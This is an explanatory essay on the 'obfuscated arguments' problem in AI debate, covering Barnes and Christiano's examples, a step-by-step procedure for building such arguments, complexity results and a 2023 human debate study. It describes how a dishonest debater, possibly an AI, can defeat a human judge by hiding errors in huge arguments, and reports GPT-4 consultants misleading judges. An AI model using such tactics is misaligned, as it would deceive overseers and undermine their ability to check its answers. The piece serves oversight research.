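The repairs to the debate rules depend on the honest debater knowing where the opponent's argument goes wrong. But a debater can be sure that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument is wrong. If the dishonest debater doesn't know either, the honest debater can't find the wrong step by asking.

Barnes and colleagues called this the long computation problem, and when they wrote up the 2019 experiments, they planned to work on it next. Their rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it, so a dishonest debater could make up a very large, slightly flawed argument and claim that it supported their answer.

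### The water pipes

Barnes had run into the problem while arguing both sides of a puzzle about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was sure that without friction or other energy loss, the pipes had to squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Any correct argument for a difference would therefore have to mention friction or some other loss.

She then found an argument for a difference that mentioned neither. It uses the Bernoulli principle, which relates the pressure of a moving fluid to its speed:

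1. If water flows without losing energy or changing height, the pressure is lower where it flows faster.
2. In the puzzle, this suggests that the pressure is higher in one pipe than in the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt farther.
4. So one pipe squirts farther than the other.

Barnes believed each of these steps when she considered it separately. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't point to the flaw. The flaw is probably in the third step. Slow water at high pressure can carry as much energy as fast water at low pressure, so the pressure inside a pipe doesn't by itself determine how fast the water leaves.

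Barnes was playing both sides, so the dishonest debater knew nothing that the honest one didn't. The argument worked because both debaters were confused in the same way.

The honest debater could still win if the judge found the point about perpetual motion simpler and more convincing, but the judge would have to weigh two whole arguments against each other. Barnes and colleagues wanted the verdict to depend on one very small claim, which they thought was more likely to work in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

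### Searching without knowing where to look

The write-up also describes two mathematical versions of the problem. In one, the debaters disagree about whether any string of zeros and ones passes a certain test. The honest debater has an indirect argument that such a string exists but hasn't found one. The dishonest debater says none exists and supports this with two claims: no string beginning with 0 passes, and no string beginning with 1 passes.

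The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but has to guess which. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen half by the second digit, and the honest debater has to guess again. If the strings have 40 digits and only one passes, the honest debater will reach it about once in a trillion debates.

The other version shows how a dishonest debater can spread out an error until it almost disappears. Both debaters can count something exactly over short ranges but can only estimate it over long ones, except for one long range whose exact total they know. The dishonest debater claims that this total is 8 higher than it is.

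To defend the claim, the dishonest debater estimates the count in each half of the range. The estimates add up to about 8 less than the false total, so the dishonest debater adds 4 to each. The honest debater can only estimate the halves too, and can't tell that either figure is 4 too high. Splitting the range further leaves the figure for each quarter about 2 too high, and the figure for each eighth about 1 too high.

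After ten splits there are 1,024 ranges, each short enough for both debaters to count exactly. If the estimates were accurate, only about 8 of these ranges have a wrong count. The honest debater has picked a branch at random at each split, so they reach a wrong count in only about one debate in 128. More accurate estimates leave fewer errors for the honest debater to find, so expertise can also help the dishonest debater.

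### Obfuscated arguments and their honest twins

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano were calling these "obfuscated arguments". Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is wrong. A few faulty steps make the argument invalid, but neither debater knows where they are, and the argument is so large that a simple search is unlikely to find them. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

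These arguments can defeat an honest debater because they look like some sound arguments, which are also too large to search for errors and depend on so many steps that a few errors would ruin them. A dishonest debater can say that a sound argument of this kind contains errors somewhere and claim not to know where.

| | Sound argument | Obfuscated argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debater who made the argument | Honest | Dishonest |
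| What this debater tells the judge | An error is unlikely enough that you should trust the argument. | An error is unlikely enough that you should trust the argument. |
| What the opponent tells the judge | There is probably an error somewhere, but I can't find it. | There is probably an error somewhere, but I can't find it. |
| What the judge finds on checking one step | The step is correct. | The step is almost always correct. |

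The honest debater could break the tie by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found an error if there had been one. Barnes and Christiano therefore specify in their description of the problem that the honest debater can't do this. The honest debater may fail because the opponent wouldn't have found an error, or because the honest debater doesn't know whether they would have. The honest debater may also know that the opponent would have found one, but only from an intuition built up over many examples, which is hard to justify in a debate.

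Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate might fail when playing well takes more computation than the debaters can do. Barnes and Christiano said they had added only the observation that a dishonest debater can often create this situation in an ordinary-language debate between people. They thought this might mean that fairly general dishonest strategies could exploit the weakness, and that it wasn't limited to special cases.

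### The RSA-2048 example

In the researchers' simplest illustration, the debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, can be divided into smaller factors. It is the product of two very large primes, but finding them is extremely hard.

The honest debater says that it can, and cites a test that distinguishes primes from other numbers without finding any factors. To show that the test is reliable, the honest debater offers a proof in two parts:

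- A certain lemma (a preliminary mathematical result) is true.
- If the lemma is true, the test is always right when it says that a number isn't prime.

The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no smaller factors. They choose a number *X* such that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is as likely to be below *X* as above it. They then make two claims:

- No prime factor is smaller than *X*.
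- No prime factor is larger than *X*.

The honest debater knows from the test that at least one of these claims is false, but has no known way to reliably tell which. If they could, they could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor, and nobody knows how to do that for a number of this size. Ten rounds of splitting divide the possible factors into 1,024 ranges. At most two of these contain a factor, so an honest debater who guesses each time has at most a 1 in 512 chance of reaching one.

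The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that it must contain an error but they don't know where. As the debaters break either argument into smaller steps, they end up at a statement that one of them calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. This statement is always correct in the honest proof, but in the dishonest argument it is false on the rare occasions when the debaters have come across a factor.

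Barnes and Christiano saw no clever way for their rules to tell these cases apart. The judge would have to check enough steps of the honest proof to be sure that none was wrong. But with enough computing power for that, an elaborate debate would be unnecessary, because both debaters could write out their whole proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could look for errors in them.

The researchers didn't think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. Checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If the dishonest debater can't find an error in the proof, there probably isn't one, but the honest debater's failure to find a factor is only weak evidence that none exists. The honest debater might be able to explain this to the judge, or the rules could ban arguments that depend on a problem known to be hard.

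Barnes conceded something similar when she described the example to Filan, saying that the proof wouldn't be very long. One reader of the December update asked why the judge couldn't check every step. In other cases it is harder to tell how much a failed search for errors should count. Barnes and Christiano point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

### How to build one

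Building an obfuscated argument doesn't require knowing where the error will be. Barnes and Christiano describe a procedure that a debater can follow without even knowing whether their own answer is right:

1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
2. Make sure it is substantial enough to help your case if the judge assumes it is true.
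3. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Do the same for the claims you now have to defend.

"No prime factor is smaller than *X*" meets these conditions. It is certainly true if RSA-2048 is prime, and about 50% likely if it isn't. Once the judge accepts it, the dishonest debater only has to rule out factors above *X*. It is also the kind of claim someone might make in an honest search for factors.

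After many repetitions, the debater may end up defending a claim that happens to be true. If not, they have collected many substantial false claims that the judge is willing to assume, and enough of these make it easy to support a false conclusion.

### The same procedure in formal logic

Barnes and Christiano also give a version where one can prove how well the error is hidden. In logic, *P* ⇒ *Q* means "if *P*, then *Q*", and is false only when *P* is true and *Q* is false.

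Suppose the dishonest debater wants to defend a false statement, *F*. They pick another statement, *A*, that has a 50% chance of being true, and make two claims:

- *A*
- *A* ⇒ *F*

Since *F* is false, exactly one of the claims "*A* is true" and "*A* implies *F*" is false. It's the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true, because a true statement can't imply a false one. An opponent who doesn't know whether *A* is true can't tell which claim to challenge.

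The dishonest debater now defends each claim in the same way, using two more statements, *B* and *C*, that also have a 50% chance of being true. To defend *A*, they claim that *B* ⇒ *A* and that (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*. To defend *A* ⇒ *F*, they claim that *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) and that (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*). Only one of these four claims is false:

| *A* | *B* | *C* | The false claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
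| False | True | Either | *B* ⇒ *A* |
| False | False | Either | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* |
| True | Either | True | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| True | Either | False | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |

If *A*, *B* and *C* are independent, each of the four claims has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. Another round of splitting gives eight claims, only one of them false. After *d* rounds there are 2<sup>*d*</sup> claims, so a debater who chooses branches at random reaches the false one with probability 1/2<sup>*d*</sup>. After ten rounds, that probability is 1 in 1,024.

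Checking a few more leaves hardly helps. Suppose a judge thinks an argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one false leaf among 1,024. If the judge checks one random leaf and finds it correct, the chance that the argument is sound rises from 50% to about 50.02%. The judge would have to check roughly 910 leaves, and find them all correct, to be 90% confident.

The logical claims soon become so long and artificial that a judge might be suspicious of them. To fool a judge in practice, a dishonest debater would have to build the same kind of argument from ordinary claims about physics.

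### The physics trees

Barnes and Christiano published three obfuscated arguments about physics puzzles, laid out as trees. The puzzles involved the iceberg, a circular train track, and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they wrote, they could have built such an argument for every physics question they had been studying, though they had not confirmed this in a systematic experiment.

Each question in a tree has an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the subquestions below it are supposed to establish its dishonest answer. In one tree, for example, answering "yes" to two subquestions is supposed to show that the answer to the main question is "It speeds up".

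There seemed to be no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every question in the tree. At the early branches, where a good choice would save the most work, it was unclear which half contained the mistake. One reader noticed that in the tree about the ball, the honest debater had spread their doubt evenly over the parts of the argument. Someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have given the same probabilities.

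The honest arguments that the researchers wrote out for comparison were not short and clear either. One had about 30 questions with less than half of the tree filled in. Another, for the puzzle with three icebergs, had more than 20 questions and reached a leaf on only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of its questions, because the writer hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotes would be available to support it. The debater would have had to rewrite that part to cover gravity and the iceberg's buoyancy in both water and air.

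In these honest arguments, the researchers found that the debaters' largest disagreement about a leaf was roughly 100% against 96%. A 4% doubt about each leaf adds up when the argument needs every leaf to be true. If 17 independent leaves each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 50%, and with 30 leaves it is about 29%. So a dishonest debater can cast serious doubt on a sound argument while accepting that each step is very probably right. The judge sees only one leaf and has to decide whether it is certain or merely very likely.

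The tactic also worked in free-text debates, outside the structured rounds. Barnes and Christiano linked to examples, including one in which the debaters took turns explaining their arguments and answering questions about them. It was less clear how much the tactic helped the dishonest debater in free-text debates, since someone who can change the subject or misread a question has less need for an elaborate argument.

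### Why the other repairs don't help

Cross-examination forces a debater to keep to one meaning, but a dishonest debater with an obfuscated argument doesn't need to change meanings. A saved copy of that debater can answer every question clearly and consistently, and it doesn't know where the error is either. The meta-debate question lets the honest debater object that a conclusion doesn't follow from the claims supporting it, but in a tree with hundreds of such steps, the honest debater still has to know which one to object to.

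The penalty for choosing the next dispute makes things worse for the honest debater. In the earlier example, the winner gains 10 points, the loser loses 10, and a debater loses 1 point for each choice. An honest debater who makes ten guesses and arrives at a sound leaf finishes on −20, while the dishonest debater, who made no choices, finishes on 10.

Proper scoring rewards accurate doubts on average, but it needs an extremely reliable judge. If one leaf in 1,024 is false and the judge wrongly rejects one true leaf in 100, most of the leaves the judge rejects will be true. The scores will then tend to favour the debater who expressed more doubt, even when the argument is sound.

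Barnes told Filan that changing the rules couldn't fix obfuscated arguments, which needed "a completely different approach".

### From NEXP down to MA

The theoretical results assumed unlimited computing power, with which an honest debater could always find the error. The team didn't expect this of real systems, but a capable model might have concepts good enough to quickly solve a problem whose full explanation in human terms was exponentially long. The researchers had hoped that debaters could spell out only the parts of that explanation that the judge needed to see.

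Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only what someone with the same computing power could verify. In complexity theory terms, if the debaters can solve only the problems in P, the class of problems that debate can solve drops from NEXP to the much weaker class MA.

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin is a powerful wizard who can't be trusted, and Arthur is a king who can toss coins but can do only fast computations. Merlin gives Arthur a proof whose length is polynomial in the size of the problem. If the right answer is yes, some proof will convince Arthur with high probability, and if it is no, any proof will probably fail. Under NEXP, the proof can be exponentially long.

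To explain the connection, Barnes gave Filan the example of an argument that holds only if all its parts are true. If the second debater has no idea where the error is, their choices are no better than random, so coin tosses could replace the debater without changing the result. That leaves one debater with an argument and a checker who follows a random path through it, much like Merlin and Arthur.

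She was less sure about arguments in which some claims have several supports, any one of which would be enough. For example, a debater might show that the water level stays the same either by comparing volumes or by moving the bubble to the top of the iceberg. An error in one of these arguments doesn't refute the conclusion if the other is sound, so it's less clear what a random search would prove. Barnes said the proofs linking debate to Merlin–Arthur protocols had been "a bit of a headache" and that the researchers still weren't sure they had got everything right.

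Barnes and Christiano thought the restriction had already caused serious problems in their experiments with people, whatever the status of the proofs. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident in an answer, but they can much less often write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that justifies this confidence in steps a layperson can check. An expert may use concepts that shorten a long explanation, and may trust those concepts because of experience rather than an argument from simpler principles.

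An AI system could have the same trouble. The concepts it uses to answer a question quickly might not help it find an error in an argument with a very different structure. The arguments that people can follow may be so long and unwieldy that the system can't find an error in them, or can find one but can't convince the judge that it is an error.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, describes this as a gap between the steps an AI system can judge and those a person can. Suppose a system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and explaining each step to a person takes another 1,000. A complete explanation would have a million steps. In a two-level debate, one debater writes out the 1,000 short steps, the other picks the faulty one, and the first debater explains only that step. The debate takes about 2,000 steps instead of a million.

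This saving depends on the second debater knowing which step to pick. A dishonest debater can fill the 1,000 steps with definite answers to questions that neither debater can answer, and make exactly one of those answers wrong. The honest debater would then have to go through all 1,000 explanations to be sure of finding the wrong answer, and that takes a million steps again.

### Could the judge distrust long arguments?

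The simplest defence would be to distrust long, complicated arguments, especially those that one error would bring down. A judge who rejected every such argument would also reject right answers, because the honest argument trees were long too, and an error in any one of many places could have undermined them.

Another possible warning sign is that an obfuscated argument doesn't reflect how anyone came to believe its conclusion. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this sign would work either, because honest debaters may have reached their answer through shortcuts or instinct. In the debate, they have to justify the shortcut or build a longer argument without it, and that longer argument won't reflect their own thinking.

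A reader of the December update suggested starting a debate about whether the dishonest argument was of this suspicious kind. The reply called this the obvious next step, but pointed out that the honest debater might only be able to say that one approach to a physics problem feels cleaner than another. An expert's suspicion of the argument isn't enough if they can't explain it to the judge.

Barnes told Filan she has a sense that arguments about energy in mechanics are usually simpler than arguments about forces, so a complicated argument about forces might look fishy to her. She said she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics. In most debates, a judge would not know this either.

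The honest debater could try to defend the intuition by saying that energy arguments have worked better on past problems. To check this in a debate, they would split those problems into two halves and claim that energy arguments did better on each half. The opponent could then challenge whichever claim was false. But a person or model that has learned from many examples won't remember how well an approach did on each of them. Neither debater would know which half to challenge, so the original problem would remain.

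Another reader proposed that both debaters write detailed arguments in language the judge could understand, and read each other's before the debate. They could then quote short passages to the judge. The honest debater would look for a contradiction or an unsupported statement in the other's argument, and the dishonest debater would have to point to the sentences that supported the disputed statement.

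The reply was that this would work and was close to how the researchers imagined running debate in practice. But the debaters have to write out every step of an argument, even if the judge reads only a few, so this works only for arguments of a manageable length. That brings debate back to MA. The original hope was that a short debate could settle a question even when nobody could write out the full argument.

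A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* later suggested working out when obfuscated arguments are possible. The reader observed that the dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error over many leaves. This is easy for questions about the factors of a large number, but for other questions it might be hard in a way that people could recognise. The reader also thought that some complicated lies would contradict themselves fairly quickly.

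The reply distinguished factoring from tasks such as finding the best example of something. In those tasks, a debater often knows that more work would turn up a better answer, and an opponent with more computing power can find it. You could test the answer by checking whether it changes when one side gets more resources. Factoring is harder because a debater may make no progress until they suddenly find a factor. Someone would have to show that such large gaps arise only in problems with special structure that a debate could use.

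### The same trouble in iterated amplification

Barnes and Christiano thought obfuscated arguments might also be an important limitation of iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by delegating parts of it to copies of a model. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument there is a set of subquestions that includes some the model can't answer.

For example, someone might want to know whether RSA-2048 is prime. They ask one copy of a model whether the number has a factor below *X* and another whether it has a factor above *X*. Neither copy can find one, so both answer no, and the person wrongly concludes that the number is prime. Someone who sees only the top of the tree of subquestions may not be able to distinguish this argument from one that divides the problem sensibly and reaches the right answer. The only sure way to do so may be to work through the whole tree.

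Barnes told Filan that debate and amplification had basically the same limitations. She and Christiano mostly didn't expect developers to train AI systems with debate, and imagined that the eventual method would look more like amplification. A dishonest strategy that wins in debate should correspond to a problem in amplification, so finding such a strategy was useful even if nobody used debate for training. She said Irving was more inclined to think that developers would use something like debate.

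### What the team concluded

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. An argument can meet this condition by being small enough for the debaters to find even a single error, or by being robust, meaning that its conclusion is right unless many of its parts are wrong.

A judge can check far fewer leaves when an argument is robust to a few errors. Suppose an argument has 1,024 leaves and its conclusion can be wrong only if at least a tenth of them are false. When the conclusion is wrong, checking 22 random leaves will reveal an error about 90% of the time. If a single false leaf is enough to make the conclusion wrong, the judge has to check about 922 leaves for the same chance of finding it.

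Debate could therefore still help people verify arguments that are too large for them to understand unaided. But the arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used to train the model. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough.

The researchers thought they could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws. Alternatively, they could find reasons to trust what a model has learned from its training data, so that it wouldn't have to defend that knowledge step by step in every debate. They had begun to think about the second option through "learning the prior", an idea later known as imitative generalization. They expected machine-learning experiments or theoretical work to be better for studying it than more debates between people.

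## How strong the evidence is

The case that new rules can't fix obfuscated arguments rests on a few worked examples and the team's own judgement. The team held debates for more than a year but published almost nothing that would let an outsider work out how often any tactic succeeded.

### What the team published

Barnes and colleagues describe rules, problems and examples from 2019, and Barnes and Christiano do the same for 2020. Neither write-up says how many debates took place, what share the honest debater won, or how accurate the judges were. The closest thing to a count is in the 2020 acknowledgements, where Barnes and Christiano thank four people who "took part in many debates".

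The claims about frequency are just as imprecise. Barnes and Christiano write that a dishonest debater can "often" or "frequently" create an obfuscated argument. To calculate a rate, you would need to know how many questions there were, how many times someone tried to create such an argument, and what the judges decided.

The December update links to three obfuscated argument trees, two partial honest ones and a few free-text debates. These examples illustrate the tactic, but Barnes and Christiano report no verdict for any of them, so readers can't tell whether it fooled a judge.

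Some of the supporting material was also hard to access. Readers of the update reported that one linked document, meant to show an earlier discussion of the problem, was private, and that another link gave a permission error. One reader asked whether the team would release its questions, arguments and counterclaims as a dataset, and got no reply in the comments.

The write-ups don't report how often judges make mistakes or how often dishonest debaters find problems to exploit. Barnes told Filan that if researchers assumed a rate for each, they might be able to prove things about a set of rules. Both rates matter because a judge who is accurate on average could still be easy to beat. For example, suppose a judge is right about 98% of leaves, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 30 leaves and knows which ones the judge would get wrong. If the judge's mistakes are independent,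 the debater will have at least one such leaf to choose in about 45% of debates.

### What Barnes claimed in 2021

Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with some obfuscated arguments, "eyeballed them", and decided that someone could get good at making them with practice. The team hadn't robustly shown this by experiment. She didn't think their work should necessarily convince other people, though she felt pessimistic herself.

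A reader of the December update asked whether anyone had shown the examples to other experts to see if they could find the flaw. Barnes replied, "Not systematically," and said she would be excited about people running such experiments. The evidence that the flaws were hard to find therefore came largely from the people who had built the arguments and their colleagues.

Having one person argue both sides is a weak test of whether debaters can find flaws in an argument, because people may miss a mistake for the same reason they made it. When Beth Barnes argued both sides of the water pipe puzzle, she couldn't find the flaw in her own argument from the Bernoulli principle. A specialist in fluids would probably question the step from higher pressure to a longer jet straight away. A specialist might also miss a flaw on a harder question, but the example doesn't show how often debaters who know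 their subject well do so.

For obfuscated arguments to be as damaging as the team feared, several things have to be true, and the evidence for them is uneven:

- **Debaters can build them for most questions.** The researchers thought they could do this for all of their physics puzzles. They hadn't tried other subjects systematically.
- **An equally able opponent can't find the error.** The researchers couldn't see an easy way to find it in their own examples.
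- **Judges can't tell them from sound arguments.** The researchers compared the two kinds of tree themselves and saw no obvious difference. They published no test with judges.
- **The honest debater has no better argument available.** The honest trees the researchers wrote were also long and fragile, but they may not have been the best ones possible.

By 2025, Barnes doubted two of these points. In an online discussion of newer debate rules, she wrote that her method for building obfuscated arguments might not work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. She also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics, and that they might have made their arguments more stable by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

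By a rough calculation, a single argument with 30 leaves and a 4% doubt about each has only a 29% chance of being sound. If there are three such arguments and any one would be enough, the chance that at least one is sound rises to about 65%. This assumes that the arguments don't share any mistakes, which is hard to guarantee when the same person wrote all three.

Barnes didn't think independent evidence would always be available. She mentioned Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, where a model learns to translate between languages without seeing matching texts. Such a model may translate correctly without having a short argument that the translation is right. But she said such cases might be fairly rare.

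### What a few debates can show

The team was looking for rules that worked more than 90% of the time, and changed them whenever they failed. This finds faults quickly but is a poor way to measure how often the rules work. If the honest debater wins ten debates in a row, the true win rate could still be as low as 74% at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes 29 straight wins to rule out a rate below 90%, and even then the result applies only to the dishonest debaters who took part.

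A dishonest tactic that wins reliably is much more informative, because one such tactic is enough to show that the rules don't protect honesty. Other people can also check how it works. For example, the double meaning of "the iceberg" is convincing without statistics because anyone can follow the argument and see the meaning change.

The evidence for obfuscated arguments is incomplete. In the formal logic version, one can prove that the error is equally likely to be in any of the claims. But the evidence lacks a similar demonstration in ordinary language, in which the judge picks the wrong answer even though the honest debater has played well.

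When a debater loses through poor play, the loss is weak evidence about the rules. Without transcripts and verdicts, an outsider can't tell how many losses in the OpenAI experiments happened this way.

The team favoured easy questions on which debate had failed, so even a full record of the results wouldn't show how often debate fails on ordinary questions.

### A later study with student debaters

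*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports the kind of figures that the OpenAI team did not publish. Its task resembled the reading questions that the OpenAI team tried and dropped in 2019. Two debaters read a science fiction story about 28,000 characters long and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted.

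The 19 participants worked at New York University and served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years.

The researchers chose questions that most people with only 45 seconds to spend on the story had got wrong, but that everyone with unlimited time had got right. They also left out questions that a reader could answer from one or two sentences, because a single quote might have settled those.

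A debate went as follows:

1. The judge gave an initial probability for each answer.
2. Both debaters wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. Each turn could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotes. The interface highlighted exact quotes so that the judge knew they were genuine.
3. The judge asked questions or made comments, updated the probabilities, and either ended the debate or asked for another round.
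4. In later rounds the debaters took turns, but the judge saw their replies only once both were ready. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, which could have given them away.

The judge's score was

log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Being 95% sure costs only 0.07 points if the judge is right, but 4.3 if the judge is wrong. The debaters' scores depended on the probability that the judge gave to their answer. Everyone received an hourly wage whatever their score, and leaderboards gave them a reason to try to do well.

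For comparison, the researchers ran "consultancies", in which the judge talked to a single expert who had a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. The expert could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge received as much text per round as in a debate. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, in place of the human experts, but kept human judges.

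| Format | Sessions | Correct verdicts | Average rounds | Average judge score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Human debate was the only format in which judges scored better on average than they would have by answering 50% and stopping. It also required less of the story, with debaters quoting 3.5% of it on average and consultants 5.8%.

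The advantage of debate over consultancy was only narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). With this many sessions, the observed 10-point difference is compatible with a true advantage of anywhere from about zero to 21 points. The comparison was also not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed over time.

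An accuracy of 84% would have been a failure by the OpenAI team's standard. But some of the questions were faulty, and Michael and colleagues estimated from the debaters' ratings that even a perfect judge would agree with the official answers only about 92.5% of the time. Each judge in the better half was correct in at least 90% of their debates, and the top two made no mistakes in 36 debates.

Michael and colleagues also measured why judges went wrong, and OpenAI's write-ups give no comparable figures. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25%, the judge had stopped after one round. These categories overlap and cover only about 24 debates, but they suggest that better play or more patience would prevent many honest losses. If the same was true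 of the physics debates, some of those losses weren't evidence against the debate rules.

### Why the study doesn't test obfuscated arguments

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. That is encouraging for debates about texts, but such arguments had little chance to arise.

In a reading debate, the judge lacks information but can understand it once someone supplies it. If the dishonest debater says a character left the ship willingly, the honest debater can look for and quote the passage where the crew throws him off. Both debaters have the whole story, so an honest debater who knows a claim is false can usually find out why.

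The debates were also short. They averaged 2.7 rounds and focused on a few passages, while the argument trees in the physics examples contained dozens of claims that depended on each other. Michael and colleagues say that some knowledge, such as an expert's intuition or a pattern learned from many examples, may not reduce to a few quotable facts. Barnes and Christiano expected debate to have the most trouble with this kind of knowledge.

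Unlike OpenAI, Michael and colleagues also used free text without recursion and let judges question the debaters. They wanted to find out whether debate could help people supervise experts, not to explore the limits of perfect play. They acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too easily. The study did not require dishonest debaters to try to build obfuscated arguments.

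The design lets a judge who can't follow a debate answer 50%, so a confusing debate need not produce a confident wrong verdict. But this depends on judges knowing when they are confused, and the judges in the study were overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

Success on one kind of question doesn't guarantee success on others. Michael and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with questions from the same collection, debates of one or two turns didn't help significantly, though the judges in those experiments could skim the story themselves. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael again listed the use of a single domain as a caveat.

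### The case for a higher standard

In the 2025 discussion, Barnes argued for experiments with better informed and better trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She wanted researchers to ask whether a method gets the right answer "with very high reliability", rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Showing a small difference takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

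This is close to the standard her team adopted in 2019. It suits the problem because knowing that debate is ten points better than something else does little to reassure an overseer who has to rely on a verdict. Shallow debates are also unlikely to contain obfuscated arguments, because these take time to build and search.

Baselines are still useful. If judges are right 95% of the time after a debate, you need to know how often they would have been right without it. Keeping a record is also just as important when the standard is high. Forty long debates with published transcripts and verdicts would be too few to detect a five-point improvement, but enough to show whether a method was anywhere near 90% accuracy. The transcripts would also let other physicists look for errors the debaters missed.

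Running even a moderate number of debates can take a lot of work. Michael and colleagues, for example, needed nearly a year to get from their first pilots to their final results.

Nobody seems to have run a convincing direct test of obfuscated arguments in the years after Barnes's interview. A researcher who replied to her in 2025 wrote that later experiments on supervising AI systems, whether or not they used debate, had been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem. The researcher hoped for more experiments with people and more datasets designed to probe it.

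Another researcher in the discussion proposed one such dataset. The debaters, but not the judge, would see a proof from a mathematics textbook and argue about whether it used a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could present a different, correct proof that relied on unusual techniques, so the honest debater couldn't win by finding an error. They would have to explain why a textbook would be unlikely to use that approach, a judgment that relies on the kind of expert taste Barnes thought was hard to defend in a debate.

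A direct test of the original problem could also be fairly simple. Researchers could ask some experts to write obfuscated arguments and others to write sound ones of similar length, then give both to new experts and judges who don't know which is which. The results would show whether the experts can find the errors and whether the judges can tell the two kinds of argument apart.

### People as stand-ins for models

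Even a careful test with people would leave some doubt about AI systems. The doubt is more about the debaters than the judges, because people would also judge debates between machines, at least at first. A layperson who can't tell a claim that is certain from one that is 96% likely to be true would have much the same trouble whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Barnes told a reader of the December update that models might be better than people at building obfuscated arguments, although she and Christiano thought people could often build them too. Inventing a thousand suitable claims would exhaust a person but not necessarily a model. So if people failed to make the tactic work, that would be only weak evidence that models would fail too.

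On the other hand, models might be better than people at finding errors. Barnes told Filan that people often can't say why they believe something, perhaps because they discard their reasoning after using it. Debate would reward a model for explaining itself, so a model trained this way might have better access to its own reasons. If so, an argument that defeated a human expert wouldn't necessarily defeat a model with the same knowledge.

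People are also imperfect stand-ins for an honest debater. In 8% of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. At least one honest debater lied because it seemed like the best way to win. Michael and colleagues therefore didn't tell judges to punish every lie as heavily as possible, whereas the OpenAI team had told judges to assume that one debater never lied.

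In 2023, dishonest human consultants misled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time when it defended a wrong answer. More recently, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found AI more persuasive than champion debaters. A debate rule that works against a skilled human liar may therefore fail against a current model.

*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) found that language models could keep up a coherent debate and change the beliefs of both participants and audiences. People were more critical when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved. But the models couldn't show that they understood deeper features of the debate, such as how good an argument was or whether it had supporting premises. If the systems that people want to supervise have the same gap between persuasion and understanding, the dishonest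 debater has an advantage, because it only has to sound convincing while the honest debater has to find the error.

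## Later methods that respond to the problem

Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with arguments whose errors neither debater can find. Each solves part of the problem but has a requirement, such as a readable record of what a model has learned or an argument that still holds despite a few errors.

### Making learned knowledge readable

Part of the problem comes from knowledge gained from many examples, such as a physicist's sense that energy arguments are more reliable than arguments about forces. A debater can't defend this kind of knowledge step by step without going back over all those examples.

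Barnes worked with Christiano at OpenAI on imitative generalization, a method that would go over the examples only once. Barnes told Filan that this single pass should produce an object that captures what can be learned from the examples. People could then consult this object, with help from debate or amplification, whenever someone appealed to experience.

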